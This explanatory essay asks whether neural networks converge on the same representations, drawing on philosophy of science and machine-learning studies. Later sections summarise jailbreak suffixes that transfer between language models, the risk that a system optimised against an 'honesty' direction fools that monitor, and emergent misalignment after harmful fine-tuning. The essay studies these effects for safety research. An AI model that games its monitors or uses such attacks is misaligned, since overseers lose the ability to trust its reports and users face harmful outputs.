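Different language models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

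| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | If models chose among the wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after allowing for company and architecture. On Helm, the fitted formula implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average share about 13 percentage points more of their errors than two average models do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more agreement on legal questions, where failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

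This agreement on wrong answers is what we would expect if the models had learned from texts that contain the same mistakes. It could also come from the questions. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and a model that fails has a 70% chance of choosing the most tempting one and a 15% chance of choosing each of the others. When two models both fail and choose independently, they will agree 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time, not far below the 60% on Helm. A few of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key. If so, these would make up a growing share of the errors as models improve, and accurate models would agree on them because their answers were correct.

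None of these explanations requires similar representations. Very different internal activity can lead to the same multiple-choice answer, since there are only a few options. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations might explain the shared errors, but they measured only outputs. Usama and Chang measured both. For each pair of models, they compared CKA on problems where the two gave the same answer with CKA on problems where they gave different ones. CKA was higher when the answers differed (0.951 against 0.906), and this was true of 83 of the 91 pairs. Similar outputs therefore need not go with similar representations in trained models, as Braun, Grant and Saxe had proved in 2025 for simple linear networks.

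Correlated errors matter for whether agreement between models indicates truth, because when two models choose the same false answer, the facts can't explain why they agree. If the most accurate models share the most errors, part of what models increasingly share is wrong.

### Success, truth and structure

Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories gradually approach the truth, including truths about things nobody can observe directly. Convergent realists mainly argue that the success of these theories would be a miracle if they weren't close to the truth. A theory that predicts eclipses, chemical reactions and the bending of light has probably got something right about how the world works. Applied to networks, the argument is that large networks succeed at many unrelated tasks and agree with one another,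 so they have probably found the structure of the world.

Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful but false theories, such as the theory that crystal spheres carry the planets and the theory that heat is a fluid. A theory can make good predictions and still be badly wrong about the underlying causes, so success is weaker evidence of truth than realists had claimed.

Some realists defend only the claim that successful theories tend to be right about structure, meaning how things are related, though they may be wrong about what those things are. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects. He thought light was a vibration in an elastic material, the ether, which does not exist, yet his equations survive in modern physics. The philosopher John Worrall argued in 1989 that this is typical of successful theories.

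This version suits neural networks well because the evidence for agreement comes from similarity matrices, which record how inputs relate to each other but not what they are. However, it also inherits an objection that the mathematician Max Newman published in 1928.

### Newman's objection

Newman was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Suppose a theory claims only that some relation links one thing to seven others, without specifying the relation or the things. In logic, a relation is a list of pairs. Given any eight things, such as eight spoons, we can choose one and list the seven pairs it forms with the others. That list is a relation with the right structure. The theory is therefore true of any eight things, and all we learn from it is that the world contains at least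 eight. Russell admitted in a letter that Newman was right.

The same argument applies to a similarity matrix. Suppose all large networks produce the same matrix for 1,000 photographs. We can assign its numbers to the pairs among any 1,000 things in the world, so the claim that reality shares this structure is almost empty until someone specifies which relation in reality the numbers describe.

Newman's objection does not undermine the evidence that two networks agree. Both matrices describe the same inputs in the same order, and both measure a definite relation, which is how close the activity vectors are to each other. When researchers shuffle the inputs, most of the agreement disappears. The objection applies only to the further claim that the shared structure is the structure of the world.

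One reply to Newman is to count only natural relations, such as "orbits" and "is heavier than", and exclude arbitrary ones, such as a random list of pairs of spoons. David Lewis defended a distinction like this in the 1980s. The reply works if we can tell which relations are natural, but Ramidi and Scharp use a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's to argue that we can't read this off the categories in our language. A thing is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and observed before 2050, or green and not observed before then. Both words sound artificial to us, but if we had started with them, we would have to define "green" as grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before then. Which words look artificial depends on which ones we started with, so the structure shared by networks that learned from human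 language may reflect only the categories that language started with.

Another reply is to require that the relation account for what we observe. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that this isn't enough, because the theory would then be true as long as its observable predictions were right and the world contained enough other things, however the unobserved things were related.

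The best reply is to name the relation that the networks share, because a specific claim could turn out to be false and so is not empty. Bangachev and colleagues propose that networks share a record of which objects have which attributes. They trained sparse autoencoders on many different models and found that the resulting features usually agreed across models more than the raw activity did, which supports their proposal. Huh and colleagues propose that the shared relation is how much more often than chance two events occur together.

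### The relational reading

Naming co-occurrence as the relation answers Newman's objection but makes the hypothesis more modest. *Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics only ever supported this modest version. Huh and colleagues compare representations by their similarity matrices, and their idealised networks converge on a statistic of the data. On this relational reading, networks share the co-occurrence structure of what they learned from, and the evidence doesn't require the further claim that a deeper reality lies behind that structure.

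The paper bases its alternative on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Wittgenstein pointed out that no single property is common to all games. Board games resemble card games in some ways and ball games in others, as members of a family resemble one another. On this view, categories are useful groupings that people maintain by using them. Pictures and words correspond because people use them together, within the limits of the physical world, and the geometry that networks share reflects this practice at one moment in its history.

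Ramidi and Scharp explain agreement in a similar way but give the world a larger role. "Mountain" and "trail" occur together in texts because people come across mountains and trails together. Patterns in the world cause patterns in human experience, which cause patterns in texts and pictures. Some of what networks share may come from human experience. For example, the same water can feel cold to a warmed hand and hot to a cooled one. Words for hot and cold therefore partly describe human bodies, and networks could agree perfectly about those words without learning anything about the water itself.

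The two accounts predict different results for networks trained on texts from different periods. If the shared structure mainly reflects changing practice, a network trained only on texts from 1900 should have representations less similar to a modern network's, even for things that have stayed the same, such as trees and rivers. If it mainly reflects the things themselves, the two networks should still represent trees similarly but telephones less so. Such an experiment would be hard to interpret because old and modern texts also differ in amount and quality.

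### What a state is about

Both accounts leave open what any particular state in a network represents. Similarity scores can't show whether a state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". The disjunction problem extends to the causes between the dog and the network. The state also correlates with a pattern of light and a pattern of pixels, and it is unclear why it should represent the dog instead of one of these.

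One family of answers, which philosophers call teleosemantics, holds that a state represents whatever evolution selected it to indicate. If a horse in bad light triggers a state that was selected to indicate something else, the state is in error. Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a living person assembled by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, is a problem for this view. The copy behaves just as the person would, but evolution never selected its internal states to indicate anything, so on the strict view they represent nothing.

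Neural networks have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, in which functions can also come from learning. Swampman's states would acquire meaning as he interacted with his surroundings and his successful habits became stable. A network's states could acquire meaning in training, and that meaning would depend on what counted as success and on how later layers use those states.

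If this is right, two networks can have identical similarity matrices and still represent different things. For example, one network might be trained to label photographs of animals correctly, and another to predict the next word in texts about them. Whether the second network's "dog" state represents dogs or how people write about dogs depends on that state's function, which a higher agreement score between the networks would not establish.

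### Perfect agreement about a false sky

Suppose a culture's astronomers believe that the Sun, the Moon and the planets all circle a motionless Earth, and its texts, diagrams and paintings all reflect this belief. Researchers train networks of many designs on these records, some on the texts and others on the pictures, and the networks agree perfectly on every measure. They all represent the Sun as similar to Mars, because both are wandering lights, and the Earth as unlike either.

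The relational reading describes this case well. The networks share the structure of the culture's records, and they would do so whether or not the astronomy was true. But they have also learned something about the sky, because the records contain the dates of eclipses and the position of Mars on thousands of nights, and these are accurate because the sky determined what the astronomers wrote down. Ramidi and Scharp's causal chain allows for both, since the positions came from the sky and the idea of a motionless Earth came from how the sky looks from the ground.

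The networks can be wrong about the Sun only if their states are about the Sun, which raises the disjunction problem again. If a state means whatever it correlates with in the training data, then it means "the Sun as these records describe it", and the networks make no mistake. On Shea's view, what the states are about depends on how the network is used. If it is used only to continue the culture's texts, it succeeds by matching those texts, which it does. If sailors use the same network to predict eclipses, its success depends on whether the eclipses happen as predicted, so its states can be wrong about the sky.

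Newman's objection explains why it doesn't help to say that the networks have captured the structure of the heavens. Some relation always links the Sun to Mars and excludes the Earth, such as "moves across the sky as seen from the ground". If we insist on a physical relation, such as "orbits the same star as", then the Earth belongs with Mars and the Sun does not, so the claim is false. But we know to choose that relation from astronomy, not from the networks' agreement.

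The case most seriously challenges simple convergent realism, which would count the networks' perfect agreement as evidence that the Earth is motionless. A more careful realist can say that the networks predict successfully because of what the records get right, such as the direction of Mars on a given night. That is probably true, but the networks agree just as well about what the records get wrong, so their agreement doesn't show which parts of the records are right.

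More or larger networks would not help, but a new kind of observation could. In the best-known Earth-centred system, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so it should never look almost fully lit. Through a telescope, it sometimes does. A network trained on telescope images would group the nearly full Venus with the nearly full Moon, which no text or painting in the culture had done, so it would disagree with the other networks.

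## Whether agreement among networks means they generalise as people do

Researchers usually measure agreement between networks on inputs that people selected, such as photographs of familiar objects. Networks also have to respond to other inputs, and their responses depend on which training examples they treat as similar. Hubert Dreyfus argued decades ago that machines would have no reason to see the same similarities as people. If he was right, networks could agree with one another on every measure and still generalise in ways that people would find strange.

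### Dreyfus's objection

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain*, asked what makes a new input the same type as the examples a network has learned from. (The co-author, Stuart, was Hubert's brother.) Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, developed the argument further:

1. An intelligent network has to generalise. If it has learned one response to a set of examples, it should give that response to new inputs of the same type.
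2. Any set of examples fits many definitions of "the same type".
3. People choose among these definitions by relying on their needs, desires and emotions, their bodies and a shared culture.
4. A network has none of these. If its designer limits the definitions it can learn, the network only copies the designer's judgement about one context and can't adapt to others.
5. So a network need not extend its examples as people would.

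Number puzzles illustrate the second premise. Most people continue 2, 4, 8 with 16, but 14 also fits, because the formula n² − n + 2 gives 2, 4, 8, 14. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that such puzzles have several possible answers, and that people give the same one because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable.

Dreyfus's best-known example is a story about an army project to detect tanks hidden in a forest. The network correctly sorted photographs with and without tanks, including some not used in training, but failed on a new set. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Nobody has traced the story to a documented experiment, but the mistake it describes is common. Dreyfus accepted that detecting shadows is as legitimate as detecting tanks, but objected that a machine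 whose groupings regularly differed from ours would seem stupid to us. For example, it might treat an object and its mirror image as different but all objects with some red on them as alike.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is plausible for a concept like "chair", which depends on how human bodies sit, but less so for "iron". The fourth has held up least well since 1988, when networks learned from small sets of examples that their designers had prepared. Language models now learn from an enormous range of human writing, which reflects people's needs and customs, so a network may learn what people count as a chair without having a body. Dreyfus also suspected that neural networks would fail as earlier kinds of AI had, but they have not.

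He did ask whether networks that start from different weights would find the same features. He reported that nobody had found any shared features, citing an analysis of the hidden units of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. That was weak evidence, because individual units need not correspond even in networks that represent their inputs in the same way. But the objection about human similarity doesn't depend on this evidence, which he used to argue that skills don't require a theory.

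### The reply from convergence

The case for convergence suggests an answer to Dreyfus. A network that only has to sort one set of forest photographs can rely on shadows. A network that also has to recognise tanks in the rain, count them and describe the weather can't. The full reply would go like this:

- Broad training rules out most ways of grouping inputs.
- Only one similarity structure, or a family of very similar ones, works for all the tasks.
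- People also have to cope with many tasks in the same world, so they have that structure too.
- A broadly trained network will therefore group new inputs as people do.

Comparisons between networks support at most the first two steps. They do not support the third, because networks and people have different tasks. A network might label photographs or predict words, while a person has to eat, avoid injury and get along with others. Suppose every pair of ten networks has a similarity score of 0.9, and each network has a score of 0.5 with people. Adding ten more networks that agree just as closely would be stronger evidence that the networks share a structure, but it would not make that structure more similar to people's.

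Networks match people to some extent, but in Mahner and colleagues' odd-one-out test, even the most widely shared dimensions predicted fewer than half of people's choices.

### Pictures that fool many networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In a picture, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in another with a different design or training set.

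A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results, and a high total means "cat". Changing each pixel by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the total, adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. A second classifier might have weights of the same size whose signs match the first one's on 7,500 pixels. The same changes then add 1.5 to its total through the matching pixels and subtract 0.5 through the rest, a net gain of 1. If the signs matched on only half the pixels, as they would by chance, the net gain would be 0. So an adversarial example that works on both networks is evidence that they rely on some of the same faint patterns.

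In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues tested whether these patterns are mere flaws in the networks or real information about the pictures:

1. They took a labelled photograph, such as one of a dog, and altered it slightly until a trained network classified it as something else, such as a cat.
2. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although people would still see a dog.
3. They did the same for a whole training set and trained a new network on it.
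4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

On a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the new network was right about 44% or 63% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the wrong labels, compared with 10% for guessing. Almost every training label would have looked wrong to a person, so the network must have learned from patterns that people don't use. Those patterns must also occur in real photographs of the labelled categories, or they would not have helped on the test. Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks learn the same patterns of this kind. Network designs that learned more from the altered photographs also tended to be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for another network.

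This is the best evidence for the gap in the reply to Dreyfus. The networks agree on something true of the photographs, but people would not generalise from it. This explanation does not account for every adversarial example, since Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that neither transfer between networks nor teach a new network anything useful. Adversarial changes also affect people slightly. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered to look like a cat to a network slightly more often than chance, even when the changes were very small.

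Language models have a similar weakness. In 2023 Zou and colleagues searched for strings of odd-looking text that made open models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5, which the search had not used, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers suggested that the attacks worked well on OpenAI's models partly because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Transfer can therefore come from shared training data as well as from regularities that any network would find.

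In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 models that combine vision and language, and found that images designed to attack one model almost never worked on another. The exceptions were models that were nearly copies of each other, such as two versions of one model with slightly different training data. In 2025 Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that attacks on the input can transfer between networks, whereas attacks on a network's internal activity can't unless the two networks' representations have similar enough geometry. They proved this for a simple case in which two networks compute the same function through different representations. The proposal fits the evidence from rotated networks, where activity from one network was useless in another until a map converted it. So an attack that fails to transfer doesn't prove that the two networks generalise differently.

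### Inputs unlike the training data

Adversarial examples are extreme cases that someone has searched for, but researchers have also tested networks on pictures that are merely unusual. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. A ResNet trained on ImageNet chose it only about 22% of the time, and other networks of that period also chose texture more often. Shape and texture nearly always go together in ordinary photographs, so the usual tests would not have revealed this difference.

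Networks also tend to fail on the same unusual pictures. Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures by chance. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues corrected for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two classifiers are both right or both wrong on 84% of pictures, the score is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Image networks with quite different designs scored high when compared with one another, but little better than chance when compared with people, even when the networks and the people were about equally accurate.

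A larger study by the same group in 2021 used 17 sets of unusual pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. The best networks were as accurate as people on most of the sets, but they still made different mistakes from people. Most networks made mistakes similar to one another's, even when one was trained with labels and the other without. Consistency with people often improved when the networks had ten to a thousand times more training data. In 2023 a vision transformer from Google with 22 billion parameters chose shape over texture 87% of the time. Scale has therefore closed much of the gap between networks and people on this shape-or-texture test, which counts against the claim that networks must always treat similarity differently from people.

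Networks that agree on familiar inputs do not always agree on unfamiliar ones. In 2020 Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte generated pictures of digits that one network confidently classified as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. They could do this even for networks that agreed on nearly all ordinary handwritten digits. Jha and colleagues' translators also did worse on unfamiliar text. The models of materials still agreed on strange structures but shared the same gaps, so networks that agree on unfamiliar inputs may be making the same mistake.

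Networks may differ more from people on more abstract tasks. *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025) compares over 200 networks with macaques, children, adults in the United States and adults from the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. The participants matched pictures by meaning, by the regularity of their shapes or by the relations between their parts. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices became less like people's, and so did the macaques'. This suggests that networks can differ from adult humans in ways that monkeys also do.

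### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If the world itself offered only a few good ways to group things, the missing step in the reply would be easier to defend. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed something like this. John Wentworth is an AI safety researcher whose idea has three parts:

- For most systems, a short summary contains everything that matters to things far away from the system.
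- These summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use.
- Many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will learn approximately the same summaries.

A balloon contains an enormous number of gas molecules, but the gas's temperature, pressure and volume are usually enough to predict how the balloon will affect the rest of a room. A person, an alien and a neural network would all save effort by tracking these three numbers instead of every molecule.

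Wentworth's main evidence comes from how people learn words. A child can learn "dog" from a few examples, although the examples fit countless definitions. This would be impossible unless the child already had a short list of candidate meanings. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) also cites the concepts that researchers have found inside neural networks, and Huh and colleagues' evidence of convergence. The word-learning argument is good evidence that people share such a list with each other, but weaker evidence that other minds share it, because the list could come from people's common biology, as Dreyfus would expect. The evidence from networks depends on how finely we compare them, since vision and language models agree better on broad categories than on detail.

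*Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's research programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical description describes them correctly. The description could be wrong even if many systems do learn similar abstractions. Proving theorems about it would also not show that real networks and people satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

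### Natural latents

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell later gave the mathematical claim a more precise form. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the agent infers but doesn't observe. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

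Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once we know Λ, we learn nothing more about one part by examining the other. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. If X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated regions of gas in a closed container, the temperature very nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once we know the temperature, knowing the positions of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about those in the other.

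Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that satisfies mediation. Mediation means that Bob's latent contains all the information X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's latent is shared information, because X₁ alone or X₂ alone determines it, so Bob's latent must contain it.

The proof also works in reverse. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, since learning X₁ again can't tell him anything more about X₂. He could equally choose X₂. If Alice wants a latent that Bob is certain to have whatever he chooses, she needs one that X₁ and X₂ each determine, which is the redundancy condition.

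The result tolerates small errors. Suppose Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000, initially considering every degree of bias equally likely. Both batches will nearly always have the same majority result. After seeing one batch, she has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's exact bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

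Natural latents don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. Two parts of the world have an exact one only if they are independent once we know the value of something that either part alone determines. The theorem also assumes that the agents observe the same things, divide them up in the same way and make the same predictions, but a vision network and a language model don't observe the same things. Although one agent's latent determines the other's, the function that connects them could be very complicated, so a researcher who knows that a concept is somewhere in a network's activity may still be unable to find it.

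### Trees, justice and navigation

Commenters on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised several objections to his hypothesis. One argued that a concept like "tree" depends mostly on trees, whereas "justice" also depends on human instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Another described how traditional Polynesian navigators and Western anthropologists understood the same ocean differently. The navigators imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars as they sail. The anthropologists had great difficulty understanding this method, and the navigators had as much difficulty with maps drawn from above.

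Summaries can also depend on what a mind cares about. Every mind can keep the same summary if there is room for all the relevant information. Otherwise each has to decide what to drop, and a sailor and a fish will drop different details.

Wentworth replied that values influence which natural abstractions a mind uses, but not which ones exist. Someone who has never seen snow may have no concept of it. Wentworth expects the set of abstractions to be approximately discrete, so that no concept is extremely close to "tree" without being the same concept. Two people who both have the concept can then identify it from a few examples.

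If this is right, it partly answers Dreyfus's second premise, because only a few definitions would fit a set of examples, instead of endlessly many. It doesn't answer the third. "Tank" and "sunny day" both look like natural abstractions, and both fitted the army's photographs. Even with few candidates, we still wouldn't know which one the network had learned, and human purposes made "tank" the right answer.

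### Locating honesty inside a network

The hypothesis matters to AI safety because developers would like to find concepts such as honesty inside an AI system and use them to monitor it or set its goals. If many kinds of mind share a concept, developers could identify it from a modest number of examples and trust it in new cases. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* reports that Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple representation of human values.

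A developer might record a model's activity on 200 honest and 200 dishonest statements, subtract one average from the other and treat the resulting direction as "honesty". Several concepts could produce the same direction:

- the speaker believes the statement;
- the statement is true;
- most listeners would accept the statement.

If every honest example is a plain fact that everyone knows, three concepts fit the examples perfectly: what is true, what the speaker believes and what listeners accept. They differ on a sincere mistake, an unpopular truth or a lie that everyone believes. The last case matters most for a system that knows more than the people who supervise it. Finding the same direction in five other networks would not settle which concept it represents, because all six could have learned what listeners accept. Developers would need to test the direction on statements where the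 concepts give different answers, and they can only do this where they know the right answer themselves.

Honesty is also a less obvious natural latent than temperature. The temperature of a gas can be measured in any region of it, but one conversation may not be enough to tell whether a speaker is honest, since a skilful liar tells the truth most of the time. The redundancy condition would then fail for single conversations, though it might hold roughly for long records of someone's behaviour.

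A system trained to score highly on such a direction might also find outputs that the direction marks as honest but people would not, much as a search can find pictures that a network mistakes for cats. Checking with a second network would help less than it seems if both networks have the same blind spots. Wentworth also cautioned that a precise concept isn't a safe goal. A system with a perfect definition of "a strawberry on a plate" could do great damage while producing one.

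### A shared direction for misbehaviour

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure computer code could make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Later that year, Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful material had similar directions in their activity associated with the misbehaviour, and that a direction from one model could be used to suppress misbehaviour in another. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that the misbehaviour spreads because fine-tuning on one subject damages a few shared directions that support safe behaviour across many subjects.

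Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, the first on harmful medical advice, the second on risky financial advice and the third on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For each copy they calculated a direction by averaging the difference in activity between bad and good answers to 50 questions, then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model's activity towards that direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average.

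They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model and counted the misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The intervention is good evidence that these heads contribute to the misbehaviour, although the test used only nine questions. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one copy to another, this recovered between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on how strongly the copy preferred bad answers.

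However, all three copies began with the same weights. If the original model already had a direction for harmful advice, each round of fine-tuning could have strengthened it, and the copies would share a direction without having converged. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports this possibility, because a model's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how badly it would answer them afterwards. Subliminal learning also depended on a matching starting point. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their result doesn't show that the same heads would matter in other designs or training runs. Their calculation may also be biased towards agreement, because all three directions came from the same pairs of answers, which the medical copy had written.

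A stronger test would use models that different companies trained from scratch. Researchers could fine-tune each model on different harmful material, use ordinary text to fit a rotation that maps one model's activity onto another's, and check whether a misalignment direction from the first model, after rotation, suppresses misaligned behaviour in the second. Researchers have already used rotations to transfer facts between separately trained language models, so the method is available. If the rotated direction suppressed the behaviour, that would be evidence that the models had learned the same distinction, but people would still have to judge whether it matched their own distinction between good and bad behaviour.
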